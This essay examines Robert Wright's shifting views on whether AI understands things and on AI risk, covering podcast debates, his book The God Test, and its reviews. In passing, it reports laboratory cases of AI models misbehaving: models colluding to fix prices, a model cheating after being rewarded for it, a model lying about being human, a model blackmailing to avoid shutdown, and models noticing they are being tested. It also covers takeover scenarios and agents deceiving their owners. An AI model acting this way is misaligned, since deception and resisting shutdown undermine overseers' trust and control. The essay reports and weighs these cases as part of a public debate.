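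Wright's notes to the episode, *Does AI Understand Things?* (2024), list only topics, but listeners' comments in the NonZero Newsletter (2024) describe some of Marcus's examples. In one, a chatbot could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Pfeiffer's son. In another, a Tesla ran into a jet that a human driver would have avoided, even without ever having seen one on a road.

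The first example suits a debate about language models better. Anyone who understands the word "mother" can reverse the fact, and Wright concedes in his essay that the model's failure to do so was real. One listener replied that people also know things they can't recall without the right cue. That explains some lapses, but not why a model reliably states a fact in only one direction.

Wright and Marcus also spent seven minutes on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Wright's evidence includes a paper by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, in which GPT-3 answered 40% of classic test questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%. Wright had also made up a test in which a teacher humiliates a student in front of the class, and one classmate is attracted to the student's girlfriend. When Wright asked what the classmate was feeling, ChatGPT's answer was schadenfreude.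 According to listeners, Marcus thought this could be just another statistical correlation. He may have been right, since the classic tests had been in print for years and plenty of stories feature someone who enjoys a rival's embarrassment.

A listener who sided with Marcus proposed a cleaner test, in which everyone in a society understands the principles of arithmetic but believes that 2 + 2 = 5. He argued that a model trained on their writings would answer 5 because it couldn't use the principles to correct the mistake. But the people in the example also know the principles and still make the mistake.

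Wright complained that this critic had ignored the map of meanings, and the critic answered that the map consists of statistical patterns. Both statements are true, and by then they were mostly arguing about what to call the map.

Wright raised the possibility with Labenz that AI can't get beyond what people have written, while noting that endless copies of the smartest human would be quite important anyway. Labenz pointed to systems that learn from something other than human writing. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, and other systems predict the shapes of proteins, which no person can do by looking at the sequence.

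Mathematical results from 2026 contradict the claim that language models can only repeat patterns from their training text. By June, as Wright told the law professor Alan Rozenshtein on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), AI had proved theorems that no human had managed to prove. A model can't have copied those proofs from its training text, because nobody had written them.

New Savanna's *Does AI Understand Things?* (2024) transcribes one passage of the debate, in which Marcus calls AI the most intellectually narrow field he has seen, because nearly everyone works on the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He predicts that by 2030 people will say they should have looked at other approaches sooner.

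### Training as evolution

Wright thinks next-word prediction produces so much ability because training is at least as much a process of evolution as of learning. A child learns English, but natural selection presumably gave the child's brain its equipment for representing meaning. A language model starts without the language or the equipment and acquires both in training. Similarly, human brains have neurons that detect edges, and networks trained to recognize images developed edge detectors without anyone telling them to. Wright concludes, as he told Rozenshtein, that there is in principle no limit to the mental machinery AI can reverse-engineer from the right data.

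When Wright asked whether AI researchers would accept the comparison, Labenz said many already see some merit in it. It helps explain why a model needs trillions of words while a child, who is born with the results of evolution, needs far fewer.

The mechanisms differ substantially, however. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring, while training typically adjusts a single network by calculating which way to change each connection. Wright acknowledges in his essay that feedback guides the changes. His comparison therefore fits what training produces better than how training works, and it gives no reason to expect a drive to survive, since nothing in ordinary training has to survive or reproduce. "No limit" is also a big conclusion to draw from edges and word meanings, which are everywhere in the data. It's less clear what data would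 train a machine to make decisions whose results take twenty years to appear.

The philosopher Tamler Sommers and the psychologist David Pizarro debated the analogy with Wright on their podcast Very Bad Wizards. The show notes, which Wright reposted with *The Wright Stuff*, include teasing about Sommers's scepticism but not either host's objections.

### Bender and Hanna's case against AI

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call "AI" a marketing term, in a passage quoted by Voices of VR. They say companies use the term when they stand to profit from people believing that a product can do things that in fact require human judgment, perception or creativity.

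Bender and Alexander Koller had made a more basic argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually takes the place of one of them. It does well at small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

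Unlike Searle's room, the octopus thought experiment includes a prediction about behaviour, which is that a system trained only on text couldn't give useful advice about fending off a bear. The prediction has held up badly, since chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. A defender can reply that newer chatbots have also trained on images, or that good advice still isn't understanding. But if the second reply is right, advice about bears can't be used to test for understanding.

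Wright debated Bender and Hanna on 20 January 2026. Rozenshtein remembered Wright naming things that AI can do and his guests answering that it is useless. He found the episode hard to listen to, but maybe one of the best he had heard of any podcast. His summary probably makes the guests sound cruder than they were. According to Wright's notes to *The Case Against AI* (2026), the three spent more than nine minutes on what AI is useful for, and for whom, and nearly eleven on productivity. Bender also argued that AI won't take people's jobs but will make them worse. That could be true however capable the models are, since an employer can use a very good system to make a job miserable.

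Wright told Rozenshtein that most of the scepticism he meets comes from the left, often from friends. They dismiss even warnings of an AI takeover as a way to sell shares. But a company can profit from a true warning, so a profit motive doesn't show that the warnings are false. Wright himself responded by pointing to what AI was already doing in June 2026, which included finding security flaws far better than people had, as well as the new theorems.

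### Doubting AI and wanting it slowed

After introducing Marcus, Wright first discussed with him whether Marcus's views on AI were paradoxical. Marcus thinks the systems are overrated, yet he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. These positions are reasonably consistent, because a system that sounds reliable but isn't can do a lot of harm once people depend on it. One listener gave the example of Air Canada, which was liable for a discount its chatbot had made up. Wright and Marcus spent nearly eleven minutes on whether anyone can and should slow AI down, but the notes include only the question. Marcus's complaint about narrowness suggests another reason to slow down, which is to give researchers time to try something else.

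The listener who mentioned Air Canada agreed with Marcus about understanding but thought a slowdown was impossible. He argued that a US tax on AI would just send the research abroad. Labenz, by contrast, was impressed by the models and worried about where they might lead, but in August 2024 he wasn't calling for a pause. He wanted people to adopt existing models quickly, especially as AI doctors, and companies to be more careful about training enormous new models.

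Wright interviewed Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, in September 2024 for *AI Snake Oil* (2024), an episode named after the book Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor. The following April, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay on their idea of AI as a "normal technology". They compare AI to electricity and, in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), say that this doesn't understate its impact. They criticize both utopians and doomers for treating AI as something like a separate species.

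This argument is harder for Wright to answer than the stochastic parrot argument, because better models don't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades because organizations are slow to change how they work, and a machine that can prove theorems doesn't by itself change how a hospital runs. If they are right, there is much less reason for Wright's worry that AI will disrupt jobs and friendships faster than people can adapt. In Overtime, he and Narayanan spent more than twenty minutes on whether AI progress can or should be slowed.

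Wright's questions changed over repeated conversations with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. In *Is the AI "Revolution" Overblown?* (2025), recorded in January 2025, they talked for nearly twelve minutes about whether language models were reaching a plateau. Thirteen months later, in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2026), they discussed whether AI had already reached general, human-level intelligence. In May 2026 they began *Is the AI Takeoff Starting?* (2026) by asking whether AI is a normal technology. They then spent ten minutes on Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking skills, and on the curve that the evaluation group METR uses to track how long a task AI agents can complete. The plateau they had discussed in 2025 had not arrived, and the following month Wright told Rozenshtein that scepticism about what AI can do would soon stop being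 the problem.

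## What Wright now says about AI risk, and what changed his mind

Since at least 2023, Wright has worried about what AI will do to society, and he has grown more worried since. He used to dismiss the idea of an AI takeover, but he now thinks nobody has refuted it.

### From the 2023 newsletter to *The God Test*

When the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, Wright asked in *Are AI luminaries too freaked out by their creation?* (2023) whether extinction was the AI danger that most needed the world's attention. Narayanan and two co-authors had argued that people misusing AI could do the same damage long before a rogue AI could, and Wright thought they were probably right. He imagined somebody engineering a virus, or sending out an army of robot hackers to disable power grids. He compared the combined effect of more ordinary disturbances to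 a storm that leaves no nation untouched. That might not be an existential threat, he wrote, but it was "enough to make you want to press pause". So he already wanted to slow AI down before he took the takeover scenario seriously.

By February 2026 Wright was discussing with the psychologist Paul Bloom his view that "we're failing the AI test", a heading in the notes to *The AI Apocalypse Cometh?* (2026). In *The God Test* (2026), published that June, he describes an "awe spectrum" that runs from the dread of the doomers to the wonder of those who want AI as fast as possible, and says anyone who isn't somewhere on it doesn't understand the situation. He considers AI a threshold in the planet's history because it is the first advanced intelligence not based on carbon, and because it is arriving just as technology links human minds into what the Jesuit paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin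 called the noosphere, a sort of global brain.

The title refers to the tests God sets in the Bible, in which people can be saved but have to improve their behavior first. Wright is agnostic about whether anyone set this one.

Rozenshtein pointed out that the book spends more time on AI going rogue than on people using it to do harm. Wright agreed, but said this was partly because readers need more persuading about rogue AI. He is more certain that AI will disrupt jobs, relationships and security, and he considers that disruption more important in the near term.

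### His estimates

Wright gave Shapira several forecasts in June 2026, and they are easy to confuse because they cover different outcomes and periods.

| Outcome | Period | Wright's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total human extinction | 100 years | Closer to 5% than to 0 |
| No modern humans living decent lives | By the end of the same 100 years | 4 or 5% |
| A catastrophe without precedent in how many people suffer or die, and for how long | 100 years | He wished he could say less than 50% |
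| Things getting "really bad" | 10 to 30 years | Above 50% |
| Something worse than the Second World War, unless we change course | 25 years | "Pretty good" chances |
| Dystopia | About 8 years | "Disturbingly likely" |

The second estimate is strange. A lasting tyranny could leave billions of people alive without decent lives, so that outcome should be noticeably more likely than extinction. Shapira supplied the definition, and Wright was probably still thinking about extinction when he answered. When Shapira brought up nuclear war a moment later, Wright replied that seven humans wandering around in the rubble would not count as extinction.

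Shapira thought 5% was low. He put the chance of a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age alone above 5%. He also said that Wright was writing as if humanity's fate were in serious doubt while giving it 19-to-1 odds in its favor, which made the God test sound fairly easy to pass.

Wright answered that a one-in-twenty chance should be enough to get anyone's attention, and that passing would require things to be going pretty well, not just survival. His first granddaughter had been born about five weeks earlier, and he was thinking about the next 10, 20 or 30 years of her life rather than the next hundred. He said that if he didn't sound like the prophet Jeremiah, Shapira was misunderstanding him.

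This is a good reply, so the extinction figure is a poor summary of how worried he is. But the larger estimates are much vaguer than the small one. Wright insists on definitions when people ask him for a number, yet he never said what would count as dystopia in 2034.

### What people will want from an AI agent

Most alignment research is about whether developers can build an honest AI that doesn't seek power. Wright's first argument is that many customers won't want one. The Cognitive Revolution quotes the book's evolutionary version of this argument: "Evolution asks not what traits are possible, but what traits get selected."

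His example is an agent that negotiates the sale of his next book when only one publisher is interested. An honest agent might tell the publisher that Wright has no other offers and would have to accept a dollar. Wright would rather have an agent that says he is talking to a lot of people and may be having lunch with a publisher right now. He made a similar point about power to Labenz. A company that tells an agent to maximize its revenue on social media will want the agent to notice who is influential, curry favour with them and gain influence itself. So even if AI had no natural tendency to deceive or seek power, customers would want agents that did.

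Managers may not look closely at how an AI agent gets its results. Wright compared this to how companies often treat employees, asking no questions as long as nobody gets arrested. An agent might carry out a months-long strategy that its owner doesn't understand, and receive approval only at the end.

An agent that bluffs a publisher on Wright's behalf is still doing what Wright wants. The argument supports a loss of control only if the agent also comes to deceive its owner, and Labenz gave some evidence that this could happen. He co-authored a paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave much more widely. Someone at Anthropic had told him that a model rewarded for cheating in training can start cheating in general. Anthropic tries to prevent this by telling the model that cheating is allowed in that particular exercise. The same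 person said there would probably be a problem if companies trained models in long competitive environments where deception is often rewarded. Labenz expects a lot of economic pressure to train models this way.

Wright also cites an experiment, a couple of years old by June 2026, in which two language models played rival companies selling the same product. The researchers told each model to maximize profit, let it set its own price and let the two communicate. By Wright's account, the models settled into a price-fixing scheme that would break antitrust law.

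Suppose two companies each earn 10 a month if both keep prices high and 6 if both cut them. A company that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one month, until the rival responds. Undercutting therefore gains it 5 once and loses it 4 every month afterwards. If the two expect to compete for long, both do better by keeping prices high, and their customers pay more.

Wright told Labenz that he uses the study mainly to show that machines can recognize a non-zero-sum situation and cooperate, including in ways nobody planned. That is a fair use, but the study is weaker evidence of bad character, because the researchers had asked for profit and provided the means to collude. Labenz mentioned similar behaviour in Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a vending-machine business, but the person at Anthropic wasn't too worried about that, partly because models can often detect that they are being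 tested.

### Disorder and the race with China

In his second argument, Wright expects AI to disrupt work, education, family life, romance and mental health at roughly the same time, while huge numbers of bots try to persuade people of things. This argument doesn't require AI to want or hide anything.

Wright thinks this much disorder would make authoritarian rule more likely, because people are most willing to accept a strongman when things seem out of control. His example is Germany between the wars. AI would then give the new ruler excellent tools for surveillance and persuasion. But the Depression also hit the United States hard without ending its democracy, so disorder doesn't always lead to dictatorship, and how much it raises the risk depends on the institutions a country starts with. Wright thinks American society is already politically destabilized.

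The third argument applies this to the race with China. Amodei believes that democracies have to reach superintelligence before autocracies do, and Wright thinks he is sincere, unlike some people in Silicon Valley who just use China to fend off regulators. But in his interview with Lichtenberg, Wright called the idea of an existential race a "suicidal ideology". He argues that a race speeds up AI, rapid change produces disorder, and disorder could bring authoritarianism to America "through the back door". He told Shapira that China would probably handle the disruption better because its government will regulate more aggressively, and in some ways more repressively.

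He also doubts that China wants to impose its system of government on other countries, and says he would happily debate this for ten hours. But the argument about the back door doesn't depend on this, because rapid change could damage American democracy however hostile China is. The argument doesn't by itself show that this danger is greater than the danger of losing the race. It also assumes that the winner releases what it builds. A country could in principle develop AI quickly in the laboratory and release it slowly, although companies that pay for their research by selling products would find this difficult.

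A race could also end in an attack. In March 2025 Wright interviewed Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, on the day Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. The paper introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seems about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival has a strong reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking or even by bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that countries will see this coming and not try for dominance, much as the fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack.

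Wright doesn't usually send podcasts to his newsletter's subscribers, but he sent them this one, *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, because he thought it particularly important. In his episode notes on the *Robert Wright's Nonzero* podcast page, he explained that he had failed to state his main objection during the conversation. Nuclear deterrence works because both sides know what an attack looks like. With AI the rules are fuzzier, and each country would have to know which of its actions frighten the other. Wright thinks the United States has historically been very bad at this.

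Wright's example was American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Factories in Taiwan make the best chips. When China could buy them, a war that wrecked the factories would have hurt China too, so the restrictions removed a reason for China not to invade Taiwan. If America then pulled well ahead in AI, China might even want to destroy the factories. Wright wrote that thinking this through strengthened his belief that the two countries urgently need to talk about AI and agree on some rules.

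In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics of the paper. They still held that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, and that the right stabilizing measures would help. Wright accepts the first claim. In 2026 he used it against Amodei, telling Rozenshtein that the end of the race would be dangerous if two nuclear powers believed superintelligence would bring total power, even if they were wrong.

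### The case for a lead

Labenz gave Wright his understanding of Anthropic's reasoning and invited anyone there to correct him. On this view, alignment will be very hard, and people probably can't solve it without help from powerful AI. At some point humans will stop being the smartest entities around, and whoever is building the best AI then will have to manage the handover. A developer that is well ahead can slow down at that moment and be careful, so it should race now to have time later. Labenz thought the people at Anthropic expected this to give them perhaps three to six months, in 2028 or 2029, and he didn't like the odds.

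Wright first replied that a country close to superintelligence invites the kind of attack Hendrycks had described. He also thought the plan depended on too many assumptions about alignment being right. He then admitted that his own plan, which begins with better relations with China, also leaves little room for error. But if every plan is that delicate, he said, it makes more sense to have more time to think.

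This doesn't fully answer the case for a lead, since its supporters also want more time and think they know how to get it. The disagreement is over whether a leader would stop. Three to six months is short, and a developer that has spent years racing would have to give up its advantage just when it seemed most valuable. But Wright's alternative gives nobody any extra time unless China agrees.

A recent Anthropic paper on AI systems that improve themselves annoyed Wright. The company had said the world might need a slowdown or pause and proposed to start studying how one could work. Wright was glad to see the possibility raised, but wondered why a company that had predicted this moment for years was only starting now. He asked Lichtenberg whether Anthropic had spent even a hundred dollars on the question, and suggested its coming share sale gave it reasons not to. Anthropic declined to comment.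 Labenz told Wright that people had been working for years on ways to verify an agreement, such as chips that report where they are or whether a data centre is training a new model, but he wasn't sure how much progress they had made.

### The pause he would support

Wright told Shapira that if he had a dial that controlled the speed of AI progress, he would turn it to "slow, slow, slow". He is more cautious about a pause, but would support a temporary halt to large training runs if each side could see that the other was complying, and if the halt was politically feasible and didn't create a worse danger. He fears that without enough transparency, Americans would become convinced that China was cheating and start demanding pre-emptive strikes. When Shapira suggested that drones might bomb violators, Wright said that this could itself be destabilizing.

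He describes *The God Test* as "policy-light", and says only that a pause may be in order at some point.

His conditions are sensible but very demanding. He doubts that formal inspections will be enough, and thinks agreements on AI will also need what he calls organic transparency, the knowledge countries get of each other when their scientists, performers and business people mix. That requires cognitive empathy, his term for understanding how adversaries see things without necessarily sharing their feelings. Executive Function's *The God Test*, an interview from June 2026, describes this programme as a "modest moral upgrade". Rozenshtein, who has been influenced by Wright's writing on Buddhism, wanted it to work but worried that it wouldn't. He said that even a China hawk would like to cooperate if possible, and that the hard part is building institutions that make cooperation possible.

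Timing is the biggest problem. Trust of this kind normally takes decades to build, and Wright thinks dystopia could be eight years away. He hopes fear will speed things up. After the release of Mythos, America and China agreed to begin talks on AI safety, and President Trump, who had mocked a similar policy under Biden, ordered the government to vet especially powerful models. Wright said that six weeks earlier he might not have predicted either step. But he noted that the talks were mainly about keeping such tools from terrorists and other third parties, which is much easier for two governments to agree on than slowing themselves down.

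### What changed his mind

Wright gives several reasons for his change of view, which support different parts of it. GPT-4 convinced him that AI was far more capable than he had realized. He was under contract in 2023 to write a book about cognitive empathy when the model passed his test about the humiliated student. Lichtenberg quotes his reaction as "oh sh-t".

Hinton's warning the same year made Wright reconsider the danger. Hinton had championed neural networks for forty years and had little to gain from attacking them. According to Shapira, Hinton has put the risk at around 50%, though he may say 10 to 20% out of respect for more optimistic colleagues. He is well placed to describe how the technology's rapid progress has surprised its inventors, but it is less clear that his expertise extends to what a superintelligence would want.

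These two events can't explain the whole change. By 2 June 2023, GPT-4 was out and Wright was writing in his newsletter that Hinton seemed genuinely haunted by extinction, but Wright still didn't think a rogue AI was the main problem. He told Shapira that he became more convinced during the couple of years he spent writing the book, so what he learned then probably changed his view of a takeover more than the two events did.

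Laboratory evidence helped change Wright's mind. Besides the price-fixing study, *The God Test* cites GPT-4's lie about being human and, according to Publishers Weekly's review, a test in which Claude attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Wright thinks such results have vindicated Yudkowsky to an impressive extent. They partly answer Wright's question from 2010, since they show models deceiving people as a means to an end without any evolutionary history of status-seeking. But researchers designed these situations to find out whether a model would misbehave, so the results are little guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use.

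The last reason is that Wright tried to refute Yudkowsky's arguments and couldn't. He is far less confident than Yudkowsky that AI will develop goals at odds with ours, and says only that the possibility is "not radically implausible". Failing to refute an argument is fairly weak evidence for its conclusion, particularly when the argument concerns machines that don't exist yet. But it is a good reason to stop ignoring a risk and give it a probability of a few per cent, which is roughly what Wright has done.

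### How critics received the book

Publishers Weekly called *The God Test* "intriguing but unconvincing". Bayesian Investor's review, *The God Test* (2026), also had reservations, though the reviewer already shared many of the book's fears. The reviewer thought Wright was partly trying to show Yudkowsky how to warn people properly, and that he fell somewhat short. The reviewer also rated Wright's view of AI an 11 on Nate Silver's scale for the importance of technologies, because Wright ranks AI above the origin of language. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) presents Teilhard as Wright's "own sage" and compares Wright's use of him to Peter Thiel's borrowing from Tolkien.

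Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, interviewed Wright in August for *Are We Building a God?* (2026). He asked why a superintelligence would ever seek power, a question Wright had asked Yudkowsky sixteen years earlier, and pressed him on whether extinction was a realistic possibility or just "science-fiction doomerism". Wright's June estimates partly answer the second question, because he could rule out extinction and still expect a catastrophe. Later that month Wright talked to Coleman Hughes of The Free Press for *This Is How AI Starts a Nuclear War* (2026), a title that fits his warnings about how a race between two nuclear powers might end.

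Jacob Bacharach's review in The New Republic, *Adopt AI or Die?* (August 2026), begins with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because you could lose everything if you wrongly disbelieve. Diderot replied that an imam could make the same argument. Bacharach says Wright wants readers to bet that AI is a god, a devil or a successor species, when it might be an industrial technology or a clever trick. He also brings up Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures everyone who failed to help create it.

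The basilisk is a poor comparison, since it gives people a reason to build AI and Wright wants them to slow down. Diderot's reply is more of a problem for him. If a small chance of losing everything justifies slowing down, Amodei can use the same argument about losing to China to conclude that America should race. Wright does sometimes argue from small chances, as when he told Shapira that one chance in twenty should get people's attention. But one in twenty is a large risk by most standards, and his case rests mainly on disruption that he thinks is more likely than not. A critic who rejects that part of his case would have to show that AI will change society more slowly or more gently than he expects.
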